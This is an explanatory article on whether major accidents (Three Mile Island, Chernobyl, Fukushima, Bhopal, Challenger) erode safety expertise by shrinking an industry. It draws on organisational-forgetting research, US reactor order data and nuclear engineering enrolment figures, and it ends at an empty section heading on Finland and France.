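# Does safety expertise decline when a disaster shrinks an industry?

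## What is safety expertise, and how does an industry lose it?

Safety expertise is the knowledge and skill needed to foresee, prevent and limit accidents. In a hazardous industry such as nuclear power, chemicals or spaceflight, it is spread among the engineers who design the plant, the crews who run it, the regulators who inspect it and the researchers who study how it can fail. Most of them learned much of their job from colleagues. Their salaries come from the industry's sales, or from public budgets that tend to grow and shrink with the industry.

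A major accident increases the demand for safety work because investigators publish findings, regulators write new rules, and firms have to hire people to comply. Much of this is required safety work, meaning work that law or a regulator obliges firms to pay for whether or not the industry is growing. But the accident may also set off a backlash, a sharp turn of public opinion, law or investment against the technology. If customers then cancel orders and students pick other subjects, the industry goes into a contraction, a lasting fall in its orders, output, spending or staff. It then loses the money and recruits that sustain safety expertise just as demand for that expertise rises.

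It isn't obvious which effect is larger. That depends largely on how much of the expertise relies on new construction and how quickly people lose skills they don't use. Industries also shrink for reasons unrelated to their accidents, such as high costs or the end of a government programme, so it is easy to blame an accident for losses that would have happened anyway. The answer also matters to people who worry about artificial intelligence, since a serious AI incident could lead to a rush of new safety demands and a collapse in investment at the same time.

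### Four kinds of expertise

Nuclear power illustrates each kind. Engineers use design expertise to work out how much emergency cooling water a reactor needs if its largest pipe breaks, and how quickly the pumps must deliver it. Operating expertise lets a control-room crew realise that a valve has stuck open when their instruments contradict each other. Oversight means checking other people's work with the power to stop it. An engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, might check a utility's calculation that an ageing steel pressure vessel can run for another twenty years, looking for faulty assumptions. Researchers study what nobody knows yet. For example, a scientist heats dummy fuel rods in a test rig until their metal casing bursts, records the temperature, and passes the data to the people who write the computer models that designers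 and regulators rely on.

These four groups depend on one another, but expertise can decline in one without declining in the others, even in the same industry and decade. When customers stop ordering reactors, the people who design new ones have no work, but the reactors already running need as many operators as before. A fall in orders therefore most directly threatens design know-how, the ability to design and build a new plant, vehicle or system rather than run an existing one. Operating jobs last as long as the plants stay open. Regulators' jobs depend on legislatures and on the fees that plants pay, and research jobs depend on whoever funds the laboratories.

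### Five accidents

Three of the best-known cases come from nuclear power. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of one reactor's core melted, though very little radiation got out. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran out of control during a safety test and exploded. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and fallout spread over much of Europe. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

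The chemical industry's worst disaster happened at Bhopal in India, on the night of 2 December 1984, when a pesticide plant run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide leaked some 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, over the city. It killed thousands of people, and estimates of the death toll still differ widely. In spaceflight, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because a rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at the company that made the booster had argued against launching, but their managers overruled them. An accident is therefore not in itself evidence that an industry lacked expertise, because sometimes experts recognize a danger and nobody acts on their warnings.

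### How people and practice drain away

The simplest way for an industry to lose expertise is to stop replacing the people who retire. Falling university enrolments in fields such as nuclear engineering give early warning of this, but the effect on the workforce is slow and hard to see.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 safety engineers, each of whom will work for 30 years, spread evenly from newcomers to those about to retire. About 33 retire and 33 join every year, and the average engineer has 15 years' experience. Now hiring stops for 15 years, and half the engineers retire. The 500 who remain have 15 to 30 years' experience, an average of 22.5. A manager who judges the workforce by its average experience will think it has improved, even though it has lost half its engineers.

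Multiplying headcount by average experience gives a rough total of the industry's experience in person-years. The table shows this total during and after the freeze, assuming the industry resumes hiring 33 people a year when the freeze ends.

| Year | Engineers | Average experience (years) | Total experience (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hiring stops) | 1,000 | 15 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 833 | 17.5 | 14,583 |
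| 10 | 667 | 20 | 13,333 |
| 15 (hiring resumes) | 500 | 22.5 | 11,250 |
| 20 | 500 | 17.5 | 8,750 |
| 25 | 500 | 12.5 | 6,250 |
| 30 | 500 | 7.5 | 3,750 |
| 45 | 1,000 | 15 | 15,000 |

Five years into the freeze, the industry has lost a sixth of its engineers but less than 3% of its total experience. Someone looking for damage in the first decade after an accident may find none. Total experience reaches its low point, a quarter of its original level, in year 30, when the last engineers hired before the freeze have left. That is fifteen years after hiring resumed. Headcount stays constant between years 15 and 30, so anyone who tracks only staff numbers will miss the steepest part of the fall.

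The example leaves out engineers who quit early when prospects look poor, which speeds up the loss, and retired engineers who return as consultants, which delays it. It also ignores the possibility that 500 engineers are enough for an industry half the size. That is more plausible for inspectors, whose workload depends on the number of plants, than for designers, because a design team may need a minimum number of people however little work it has.

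Years of employment can also overstate years of practice. An engineer who joined a reactor builder just before the orders stopped may have fifteen years' experience without ever having taken a new design from first sketch to working plant. Skills fade when people don't use them. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 53 studies that found almost no loss immediately after training and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year of non-use. A drop of that size takes an average performer down to roughly the 8th percentile of the freshly trained. On curves fitted to the data, half of the eventual loss came within about 48 days for mental tasks that require accuracy and about 106 days for physical tasks that require speed.

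Those measurements start when training ends, and someone with twenty years of daily practice may well retain more. But the measurements apply quite directly to emergencies, because diagnosing a fault in a reactor is a mental task in which accuracy matters, and most operators will never do it for real in their careers. Their skill can lapse even in a growing industry unless someone makes them rehearse.

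Industries that build a few very large things can also lose expertise between projects. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026), a study of Olympic Games projects, draws on research into learning and organisational memory to argue that projects separated by long gaps are at a disadvantage compared with those that follow one another regularly. Staff turnover, retirement and the reshuffling of teams make the problem worse. Even in an ordinary handover, the people who carry out a project can lose valuable information about why the people who developed it made their decisions. A reactor builder with one order a decade faces much the same problem as an Olympic host city.

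Two more kinds of loss don't show up in an industry's staff figures. The first is the loss of test facilities, which cost money even when idle and so are tempting to close when budgets fall. The data from old experiments survive, but nobody can run new ones, and the technicians who knew the rig's quirks find other jobs. The second is the loss of suppliers. A reactor needs forgings, valves and welds made to standards that few other customers ask for. If a forge or valve maker expects no orders, it has little reason to maintain the paperwork and trained staff that nuclear work requires, so it turns to other customers. The welder who knew how to make a part was never on the reactor company's payroll, so the company may not find out that the skill is gone until it next tries to buy that part.

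### What documents don't carry

Losing engineers would matter less if they could write down everything they know before they left. In a well-known paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) examined how far this is possible for nuclear weapons. They used the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections to ask whether the knowledge behind it could die out.

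Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and can therefore store, copy and pass on impersonally, in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge hasn't been put into that form "and perhaps cannot" be. People acquire it by working beside others who already have it. Some tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, and a patient interviewer could get it out of a retiring engineer in a week. Some is more like knowing how to ride a bicycle, which people have to learn by practice. Even a written document may be of little use to anyone who wasn't there when its author wrote it, so it helps to keep the term codified knowledge for what people have written down well enough, in papers, standards, code or data, for a stranger to use.

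The physicists who made the first atomic bomb badly underestimated how much tacit knowledge it would take. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi retell Edward Teller's story that his fellow physicist Eugene Wigner advised him not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Physicists assumed the hard part would be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. But Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not taken seriously, and technological skill turned out to matter as much as nuclear physics.

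If designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge that passes only from person to person, the argument goes, then that knowledge lasts only as long as each generation of designers trains another. If design work stopped and no new designers learned from the old, the knowledge would be lost with its holders. Nuclear weapons would then, "in an important (though qualified) sense", have been uninvented, and a country that wanted them back would face something closer to reinventing them than to copying them. The claim is qualified because the physics would still be in the textbooks and everybody would know that a weapon can work, which the people at Los Alamos did not know.

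The argument is good, but the evidence for it has limits. Designers have some interest in believing they are indispensable, and uninvention is still a forecast. The idea has lasted anyway. Advocates of disarmament hope for the loss of knowledge that reactor builders fear, and Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge in "unmaking" a nuclear weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions.

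In an older case, too, people had a machine but didn't know how to work it. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on *The Infinite Alphabet* (2025), physicist César Hidalgo's book about how knowledge grows and decays, retells the book's account of Moses Brown of New England. Brown had acquired a spinning machine made by two Scotsmen who had seen Richard Arkwright's system in Britain. The machine had flaws, and nobody on hand could run it properly. Production began only when Samuel Slater, who had worked such machines in Britain, crossed the Atlantic and fixed the flaws.

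### How fast do organisations forget?

Stories like these show that skill can disappear when people leave, but not how quickly. To estimate the rate, economists have studied organisational forgetting in factories and shipyards, meaning the measurable loss of an organisation's productive skill when work slows or people leave.

The measurement builds on the learning curve. Aircraft makers noticed before the Second World War that each doubling of the number of planes built cut the labour needed for the next one by a roughly constant percentage. As Bongers (2017), in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, sets it out, the hours needed for a unit are $P = aE^{\beta}$, where $a$ is the hours that the first unit took, $E$ is accumulated experience and $\beta$ is a negative number. In the simplest version $E$ is just the number of units built so far, and it can only go up.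 To allow for forgetting, economists let old experience count for less than new. In a monthly version,

$$E_t = \lambda E_{t-1} + q_t$$

where $q_t$ is the month's output and $\lambda$ is the share of last month's experience that survives. If $\lambda$ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing. The way to tell is to compare yards, or periods, with the same cumulative output but different timing. If a yard that built its ships recently needs fewer hours than one that built the same number long ago, experience must have been wearing off.

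The favourite test case is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. Bongers counts 2,580 ships of one basic design from 16 yards, which is about as close to a controlled experiment as heavy industry gets. Between December 1941 and December 1944, the labour per ship fell by 55%. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used data from 13 of the yards in their 1990 paper *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, and estimated that yards lost knowledge very quickly. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, a yard keeps 75% of its experience from one month to the next, and only 3.2% after twelve months ($0.75^{12}$).

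Even in yards that never stop, experience at a steady output of $q$ settles at $q/(1-\lambda)$, which is four months' worth of production for the same $\lambda$ of 0.75. Older experience is in effect gone. An industry like that would lose half its experience within a few months of halving its output, however much it had built before.

There is now good reason not to rely on that estimate. For *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) went back to the original records in the US National Archives and compiled richer data to account for changes in what each yard was building. Without that adjustment, a yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship will seem to be forgetting when it is really learning something new. (Bongers's study of fighter aircraft points to a similar effect. Costs fell by about 14% with each doubling of output for two earlier jets but only about 9% for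 the F-35A, which shares its assembly line with two other versions.) Thompson found far lower rates of forgetting than the earlier work had, and wrote that they "may well be zero". Hidalgo's book, as quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts Thompson's range at 3% to 6% a month, against 15% to 25% for the 1990 paper. A yard that lost 3% to 6% a month would still have between 48% and 69% of its experience after a year of building nothing.

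Economists have had a similar dispute about aircraft. Output of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner of the 1970s and early 1980s, swung widely, and its costs did not fall steadily as a learning curve would predict. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) attributed this to the loss of about 4% of accumulated experience a month, which leaves about 61% after a year. *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* (Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, 2012) disagreed. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had been economists at a rival manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, in the 1980s and had seen how a slowdown affects an assembly line. According to Clement's *Is forgetting a problem?* (2011), the three first looked at strikes, when the line workers are away but the managers stay. Costs on the L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 rose a little around each strike and soon returned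 to normal. They then built a model of production that included strikes, parts shortages and the grounding of aircraft already in service (airlines sometimes want spares taken from unfinished planes). The model tracked the MD-80's costs closely without any organisational forgetting. For the L-1011, they had to use a stand-in for parts shortages because Lockheed's figures weren't available, and forgetting then played a much smaller role.

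This is a fair criticism of the L-1011 result, but it applies less to a long contraction than it seems to. A strike ends within weeks or months, the supervisors stay throughout, and the workers come back. When an industry shrinks permanently, supervisors leave too. Kleiner and colleagues treat the parts shortages as an alternative explanation to forgetting, which is reasonable when explaining Lockheed's costs. But if the question is whether a whole industry can still build the product, a supplier that can no longer deliver may be part of the loss.

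The research closest to design work suggests that knowledge fades slowly or not at all. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* covers seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and reports that the firm learned from experience, with "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". Drawings and calculations probably last longer than a shipyard's working routines. But the firm had a run of projects to learn from, so the study doesn't show how much it would have forgotten in ten years without a commission.

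So the estimates run from a quarter of all experience every month down to nothing, with the highest of them in the worst shape. For a contraction that lasts decades, the gap between the high and middle estimates turns out not to matter very much. At 4% a month, five years without production leave under 9% of the original experience. At 25%, they leave practically none. Either way the organisation is starting again. What matters is whether the true rate is a few percent or zero, and that is exactly where the dispute now stands. (Stretching a rate measured over a few years of wartime production across a whole decade is a rough business in any case.)

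### Efficient is not the same as safe

A deeper problem is that these numbers measure hours and costs, and a yard can get quicker at building ships without getting better at building safe ones. Thompson's earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), examined Calship, one of the largest yards in the Liberty programme. Output per worker there rose impressively, but capital equipment per worker also rose, and part of the apparent learning reflected a fall in quality. Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the lives of its crew.

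The error could also run the other way. A reactor builder that takes longer over each plant after an accident may have forgotten how to build, or it may be doing checks that it used to skip, and we can't tell which from a cost curve. The forgetting studies are also about people who make things repeatedly. None of them covers inspectors or safety researchers, whose output is hard to count. Serious accidents are too rare for anyone to fit a curve to them, as economists can with ship production.

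Liu and Triantis tried to study the forgetting of safety directly in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*. They start from evidence that organisations repeatedly shift their focus to safety after a serious error, then lose that focus over time. Their model is theoretical and gives no rate of forgetting that could be applied to reactors or chemical plants. But in the process it describes, an organisation could keep all its engineers and still go back to putting other things first after a few uneventful years.

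## How much of nuclear power's decline did the accidents cause?

Nuclear power grew quickly in the 1960s and early 1970s, and then most Western countries almost stopped building reactors. In the United States, order figures show that the decline began several years before the Three Mile Island accident, although people often date it to the accident. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart*, for example, treats the accident as the start of America's turn away from nuclear energy, followed by dozens of cancelled orders and many new rules that sharply raised costs. If the accident did cause that turn, it is also to blame for much of the industry's later loss of expertise.

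### The American order book

Orders are the best measure of the decline, because an order commits a utility to pay a reactor builder and gives design engineers work years before the plant produces power. American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and four in 1975. They ordered nine more over the next three years, then none for the rest of the century. The table adds up yearly figures from the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

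| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Full-power licences issued | Operable reactors at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–74 | 143 | 16 | 41 | 55 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 17 | 70 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 | 10 | 78 |
| 1983–90 | 0 | 20 | 39 | 112 |
| 1991–96 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 109 |

The average number of orders a year fell by almost 90% between the first two periods, all before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Even these figures overstate lasting demand in the late 1970s, because American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 (Koomey and Hultman, 2011). Of the 124 cancellations in the table, 53, or 43%, came before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013), using a slightly different count, put the share at 40%. Utilities had also postponed construction of 70 reactors they had on order by the end of September 1974, according to the American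 Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

The number of operable reactors (last column) still rose from 70 to 112 in the twelve years after orders stopped, because reactors take so long to build. Anyone who judged the industry by its running plants would have thought it was growing until 1990, when its designers had already gone more than a decade without a new American order.

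### Why utilities stopped ordering

The biggest change was in demand for electricity. Demand had grown by about 7% a year since around 1960, fast enough to double in the roughly ten years it took to license and build a nuclear plant. After the oil shock of 1973, growth dropped towards 3%, at which rate doubling takes more than twenty years. Utilities had ordered more reactors than this slower growth required. They normally aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times. Koomey and Hultman calculate that the national margin reached 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984.

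Borrowing also became much more expensive. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) gives the average return on new A-rated utility bonds as 4.7% in 1965 and 13.4% in 1980. A utility that had borrowed $1 billion for a half-built reactor would have owed $47 million a year in interest at the 1965 rate and $134 million at the 1980 rate, with no electricity to sell from the plant until it was finished. Construction costs were also rising, and faster than they were for coal plants. Builders had moved to larger reactors before they had much experience with small ones, and they started building some when as little as 10% of the design was complete.

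Regulation had been tightening throughout the decade. A 1971 court ruling over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland required the government to study the environmental effects of each proposed reactor and of the alternatives to it. In 1976 California banned new nuclear sites until someone solved the problem of nuclear waste. Some of the new safety rules addressed faults found as larger reactors entered service, so not all of their cost was needless bureaucracy.

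The Energy Information Administration's 1983 study collected the reasons for all 100 reactor cancellations through the end of 1982, mostly by asking the utilities, many of which gave more than one. Utilities cited lower forecasts of demand for 52 reactors, trouble raising money for 44, and regulation for 38, though never as the only reason. They cited the better economics of other power sources for 18, and state authorities refused to approve six. The utilities' explanations may not be reliable, since these were expensive mistakes and weak demand is a less embarrassing reason than most. But utilities also cancelled 39 fossil-fuel power stations over the same years, which fear of nuclear accidents doesn't explain. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a federal report published twenty months after the accident, also listed slower growth in demand first among its five reasons.

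### What Three Mile Island added

The accident did change public opinion. In earlier polls, about 60% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Immediately after the accident, each side had about 45%. Support recovered for a few months and then fell again, partly because the official report on the accident brought a second round of news coverage. But orders had collapsed before the accident, while a clear majority still favoured nuclear power, so public hostility can't explain the collapse. It may help explain why orders never recovered.

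The accident also disrupted plants already under construction. The NRC issued no operating licences for ten months, then required approved evacuation plans before it would license a plant. Koomey and Hultman found that the shortest construction times were around five years for reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, but rose sharply for those begun in 1973 and 1974. Those later reactors would have been far enough along in 1979 for new rules to mean tearing out finished work. Koomey and Hultman call this suggestive rather than conclusive, because high interest rates and spare capacity also gave utilities reasons to build slowly.

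Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, think the accident did far more damage. By their count, utilities abandoned 32 reactors in mid-construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. But the difference can be explained by utilities first cancelling the plants that existed only on paper. All nine plants that the NRC (1982) counted as cancelled in fiscal year 1978 were still waiting for a construction permit, whereas all four cancelled in the last quarter of 1981 had one. By 1980 there were no paper plants left to cancel. Individual cancellations often had more than one cause. According to Power Magazine, Carolina Power & Light gave up two reactors at its Shearon Harris site in 1981 because of both costly safety upgrades and weak demand.

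Poberejsky and Gex also estimate what would have happened without the accident. Their method, called synthetic control, compares the United States with a weighted blend of other countries chosen to match it before 1979. The gap that opens up afterwards is the estimated effect, about 200 reactors. This is hard to believe, because if utilities had built every reactor they ever cancelled, including the 53 they dropped before the accident, the country would have had only 124 more. The other 76 would have needed new orders from companies that already had far too much capacity. The estimate includes the effects of everything that set the United States apart after 1979, including the missing orders of 1975 to 1978, whose consequences were only then starting to appear on building sites.

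### Measuring the effect across countries

Comparing many countries should make it easier to separate an accident's effect from that of local troubles. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) uses the capacity of reactors on which construction began each year in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. Construction starts respond to events much sooner than completions do. Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide, though in some groups of countries the effect wore off after ten to thirty years. Three Mile Island had a lasting effect only in the United States.

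The durations are somewhat suspect because Csereklyei ran about 30,000 regressions for each country, trying different lengths for each accident's effect, and kept the version that fitted best. This method could easily mistake an unrelated slump after an accident for the accident's effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013), reports that a 2012 study by Matthew Fuhrmann, using a different statistical model, found significant effects for both accidents. The 2013 version also found no significant effect of interest rates on construction. This counts against the financial explanation of the American decline, though perhaps less than it seems to, because many of the countries built reactors with state money.

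Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, give the largest estimate for Chernobyl. They took the 34 countries that had ever had a nuclear plant and estimated

$$y_{it} = \beta\,\text{Post}_t + \Gamma X_{it} + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the change in the number of operating reactors in country $i$ during year $t$, $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after Chernobyl and 0 before, $X_{it}$ stands for other influences such as income per head, $\gamma_i$ allows each country its own normal rate of growth, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever is left over. The number of interest is $\beta$, the change in yearly growth after the accident. In the simplest version it is −0.301, so the average country added about 0.3 fewer reactors a year. Allowing for income or for each country's own trend roughly doubles the drop. It is much larger in the 15 countries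 that were democracies in 1985 (0.70 to 1.19 fewer reactors a year) than in the other 19 (between zero and 0.30). Multiplying 0.301 by 34 countries and 38 years gives the headline result, 389 reactors that the world never got.

Makarin and colleagues count operating reactors, which is a weakness because those reflect orders placed many years before. They put the American loss at 173 reactors by extending the earlier trend, but American utilities had placed their last order eight years before Chernobyl, so the accident at most discouraged a revival. The equation also compares only before and after, so $\beta$ includes the effect of anything else that changed in the mid-1980s, such as the sharp fall in oil prices in 1986. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the work, attributed the slowdown to longer construction delays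 in democracies, which at least fits the timing better.

Their evidence on politics is more convincing. In Britain, where coal competed with nuclear power, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. After Chernobyl, those members gave 0.128 more anti-nuclear speeches a month relative to their colleagues, at a time when the average member gave 0.021. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such rise, though they had seen the same news. In the United States, members of Congress who took more money from fossil-fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, but only after the accident. This evidence doesn't show that the speeches and votes led to cancelled reactors, but it suggests how an accident can do lasting harm to an industry that already has powerful rivals.

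### Country by country

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, which led to a decision to close all its reactors by 2010. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, whose work Csereklyei summarizes, concluded that there would have been no referendum without Three Mile Island. But the government then let utilities load fuel into new plants and build others, and it did not bring the deadline forward after Chernobyl. Three Mile Island can fairly be blamed for the policy, but Swedish engineers still built and ran reactors in the 1980s.

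Italy shut down its whole nuclear fleet because of Chernobyl. Voters turned against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after the accident. The fleet was small, however, so Italy is a better example of how far a backlash can go than of how much expertise it can destroy. Finland also halted its plans for a new reactor after Chernobyl, and positive opinions of nuclear power there fell from 35% to 22%, but by 2005 the Finns were building again.

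The effect of the accidents is harder to determine in Germany. The country decided to phase out nuclear power in 2000, fourteen years after Chernobyl and under a new government that included the Green Party. A later government extended the reactors' lives. Three days after the Fukushima accident, the same government cancelled the extensions, and within three months it had committed to closing every reactor by 2022. Fukushima clearly caused that reversal, but the reversal restored and sped up an existing policy, and it is unclear how much Chernobyl contributed to the original decision.

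An accident's effect on the nuclear industry seems to depend heavily on who can use it politically. France, which had 43 reactors in 1985, kept building. Its anti-nuclear movement had no strong party behind it, unlike Germany's, though French opinion was not unusually favourable to nuclear power. Distance from the fallout doesn't explain the differences between countries either. The Kennan Institute notes that the countries nearest to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory than others, and Ukraine eventually got more than half its electricity from nuclear plants.

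Japan after the Fukushima accident of March 2011 is the clearest case. It had 54 reactors and suspended all of them, including plants that the tsunami had not touched. None was running for almost two years, from September 2013 to August 2015. Public distrust, new safety rules and court cases, all of which grew out of the accident, kept many reactors shut for years. Slow demand and high interest rates can stop a utility from ordering a new reactor, but they are poor reasons to switch off dozens that it has already paid for and burn imported fuel instead. The accident therefore caused nearly all of the halt, even if some of the older plants would have closed before long anyway.

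For the United States, Three Mile Island's share of the decline is much smaller. The accident cannot have caused the collapse in orders, but it probably contributed to some of the 71 cancellations from 1979 onwards, and it made the surviving projects slower and more expensive. It may also have delayed a recovery in the 1990s or 2000s, but nobody can show that one was coming. Koomey and Hultman judge that the other causes together mattered more, and the order figures support them. If American universities trained fewer nuclear engineers in 1985 than in 1975, most of that fall could have happened without the accident. A similar fall in Japan after 2011 would be much better evidence that an accident was to blame.

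## What happened to nuclear engineers and reactor design skills after the 1980s?

The number of Americans studying nuclear engineering, like the number of reactor orders, started to fall before Three Mile Island. Twombly, in *Undergraduate Enrollment Drop Threatens Nuclear Science*, gives Department of Energy figures of 2,095 undergraduates in 1977, the peak year, and 1,001 in 1991. By 2000 enrolment had halved again. Nuclear engineering departments trained people for operation, regulation and research as well as design, and most of their students would never have designed a reactor. A long fall in enrolment could therefore have weakened all four kinds of safety expertise.

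### Students, professors and teaching reactors

The fullest account of the 1980s is a 1990 study by a committee of the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, which surveyed university departments. Bachelor's degrees peaked at about 850 in 1980 and fell below 500 by 1988. The class of 1980 had mostly chosen the subject before the accident, so the peak doesn't show that students were unaffected by it. Master's degrees take only a year or two, so they would reflect a reaction sooner. According to the National Academies' *The Status of U.S. Nuclear Engineering Education*, universities awarded about a third fewer master's degrees in 1979–80. Doctorates held steady at about 100 a year, though nearly half the doctoral students were foreign nationals.

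Nuclear engineering professors were getting old. Departments had hired heavily between 1955 and 1970, expecting more growth, and then almost stopped. By the time of the survey, 23% of the faculty were over 60 and only 17% were 40 or younger. Their median age in 1987 was 58, compared with 46 for engineering as a whole. It takes at least eight years to turn a first-year student into someone who can teach the subject, so departments had to start looking for successors well before their professors retired. Much of the faculty's research had also moved away from power reactors. Fusion and plasma physics received 44% of the departments' research money, and civilian nuclear power received less than 15%.

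Many students in 1990 believed that demand for nuclear engineers was falling. The National Academies committee said this was incorrect, because power companies still needed them and so did the Department of Energy, which had old weapons sites to clean up. Its study forecast a shortage by the mid-1990s. IEEE Spectrum's *Core Studies Make Comeback*, written around 2001, found that supply had matched demand until 1998, because the industry was hiring few engineers while enrolment fell. The students were therefore right about the job market they would graduate into, though not about the long run. Employers started to struggle to hire after 1998, and soon there were three jobs for every graduate.

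The enrolment figures for the early 1990s conflict. IEEE Spectrum reports that the number of third- and fourth-year students fell from 1,800 in 1992 to just over 500 in 2000, but Twombly gives 1,001 for 1991, and enrolment almost certainly didn't nearly double in a year. The National Research Council committee counted 2,603 students in the late 1980s, about 1,400 of them graduate students and about 1,200 in their third or fourth year. That is consistent with Twombly's figure and with the number of degrees awarded, since two year groups of 500 to 600 would produce roughly 500 graduates a year. With 1,800 students in those two years, universities would have awarded about 900 degrees a year, more than at the 1980 peak. The 1992 figure may include first- and second-year students.

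The low point is more certain. *Readiness of the U.S. Nuclear Workforce for 21st Century Challenges* (American Physical Society, 2008) puts undergraduate enrolment at 480 in 1999, close to IEEE Spectrum's figure for 2000. If both figures cover the same two year groups as the older series, enrolment had fallen by 77% since 1977, and universities were producing at most about 250 new nuclear engineers a year.

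Universities responded by closing departments and reactors. The United States had 70 nuclear engineering programmes in 1975 and 57 in 1989, and Cornell and the University of Virginia shut their departments in the 1990s. Federal money helped enrolment quadruple from its low by 2007, but in 2008 the country still had only 30 departments, down from 66 in the early 1980s, and 25 university reactors, down from 63. Students use those reactors to learn how a chain reaction behaves when they move a control rod, and a university that has dismantled one is unlikely to build another.

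Two smaller professions fared differently. Barely enough health physicists, who protect workers and the public from radiation, were graduating to replace those retiring. APS reports about 167 retirements a year in 2004 and between 130 and 200 graduates a year over the next few years, though hospitals and other employers also wanted those graduates. Nuclear chemistry nearly disappeared from American universities, which awarded 24 doctorates in 1976 and fewer than two a year by 2004. Yet APS found no obvious damage to the nuclear weapons laboratories, which had always taught much of the work themselves. The closure of a university course is therefore weak evidence of lost expertise if employers still have experts who can train new staff.

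### The retirements that everyone expected

Around 2001, three in ten of the nuclear engineers who had joined the industry in the 1960s and 1970s were due to retire within five years. In 2008, APS expected about 35% of nuclear workers to reach retirement age within five years. American reactor builders, utilities and the NRC then employed about 8,000 engineers with nuclear training. If 35% of them had left over five years, employers would have needed 560 replacements a year, but they were hiring only about 160 new nuclear engineering graduates a year.

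Employers got most of the rest from elsewhere. Reactor builders hired far more mechanical engineers than nuclear engineers and taught them about reactors. Veterans of the nuclear navy filled other jobs. APS thought this could work as long as the number of reactors stayed about the same, and it seems to have been right. The *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey*, from the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE), cites a 2024 government report that put 17% of the nuclear workforce over 55 and 23% under 30. People still describe this workforce as ageing, and it does have fewer young people than the rest of the energy industry. But it would be much older if the industry had failed to replace the people who were close to retirement in 2008. The figures cover everybody in the industry, not just engineers, and they don't show how much the newcomers learned from the people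 they replaced.

In Europe, the French utility EDF similarly expected around 2010 that half the staff of its nuclear branch would retire by 2015, according to Electricity Forum's *Nuclear's lost generation of workers*. Jorma Aurela, chief engineer at Finland's energy department, graduated just before Chernobyl. As a young man he sometimes hid his field by telling people he was studying history, and he estimated that about half his classmates had left it.

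### Japan after Fukushima

In Japan, where the accident clearly caused the industry's halt, interest in nuclear jobs fell at once. About 1,900 students came to the annual careers fair of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade body, before March 2011, and about 500 came to the next one. Nuclear engineering students kept coming in similar numbers, and most of the drop was among students of other subjects, such as mechanical and electrical engineering. If Japanese companies depend on such people as much as American reactor builders do, enrolment figures for nuclear courses would not show most of the damage.

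The fair lost nearly three-quarters of its visitors in one year, and the accident and the shutdown almost certainly explain most of that drop. However, attendance measures only interest, and companies with idle reactors had less reason to recruit.

American students reacted quite differently to the Fukushima accident. ORISE counted 524 bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering in 2011 and 652 in 2015, and many of the 2015 graduates would have chosen the subject after the accident. American reactors were still running, and the industry was planning new ones. Students seem to pay more attention to whether their own country's industry has a future than to whether the technology has had an accident.

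### Building again in Finland and France

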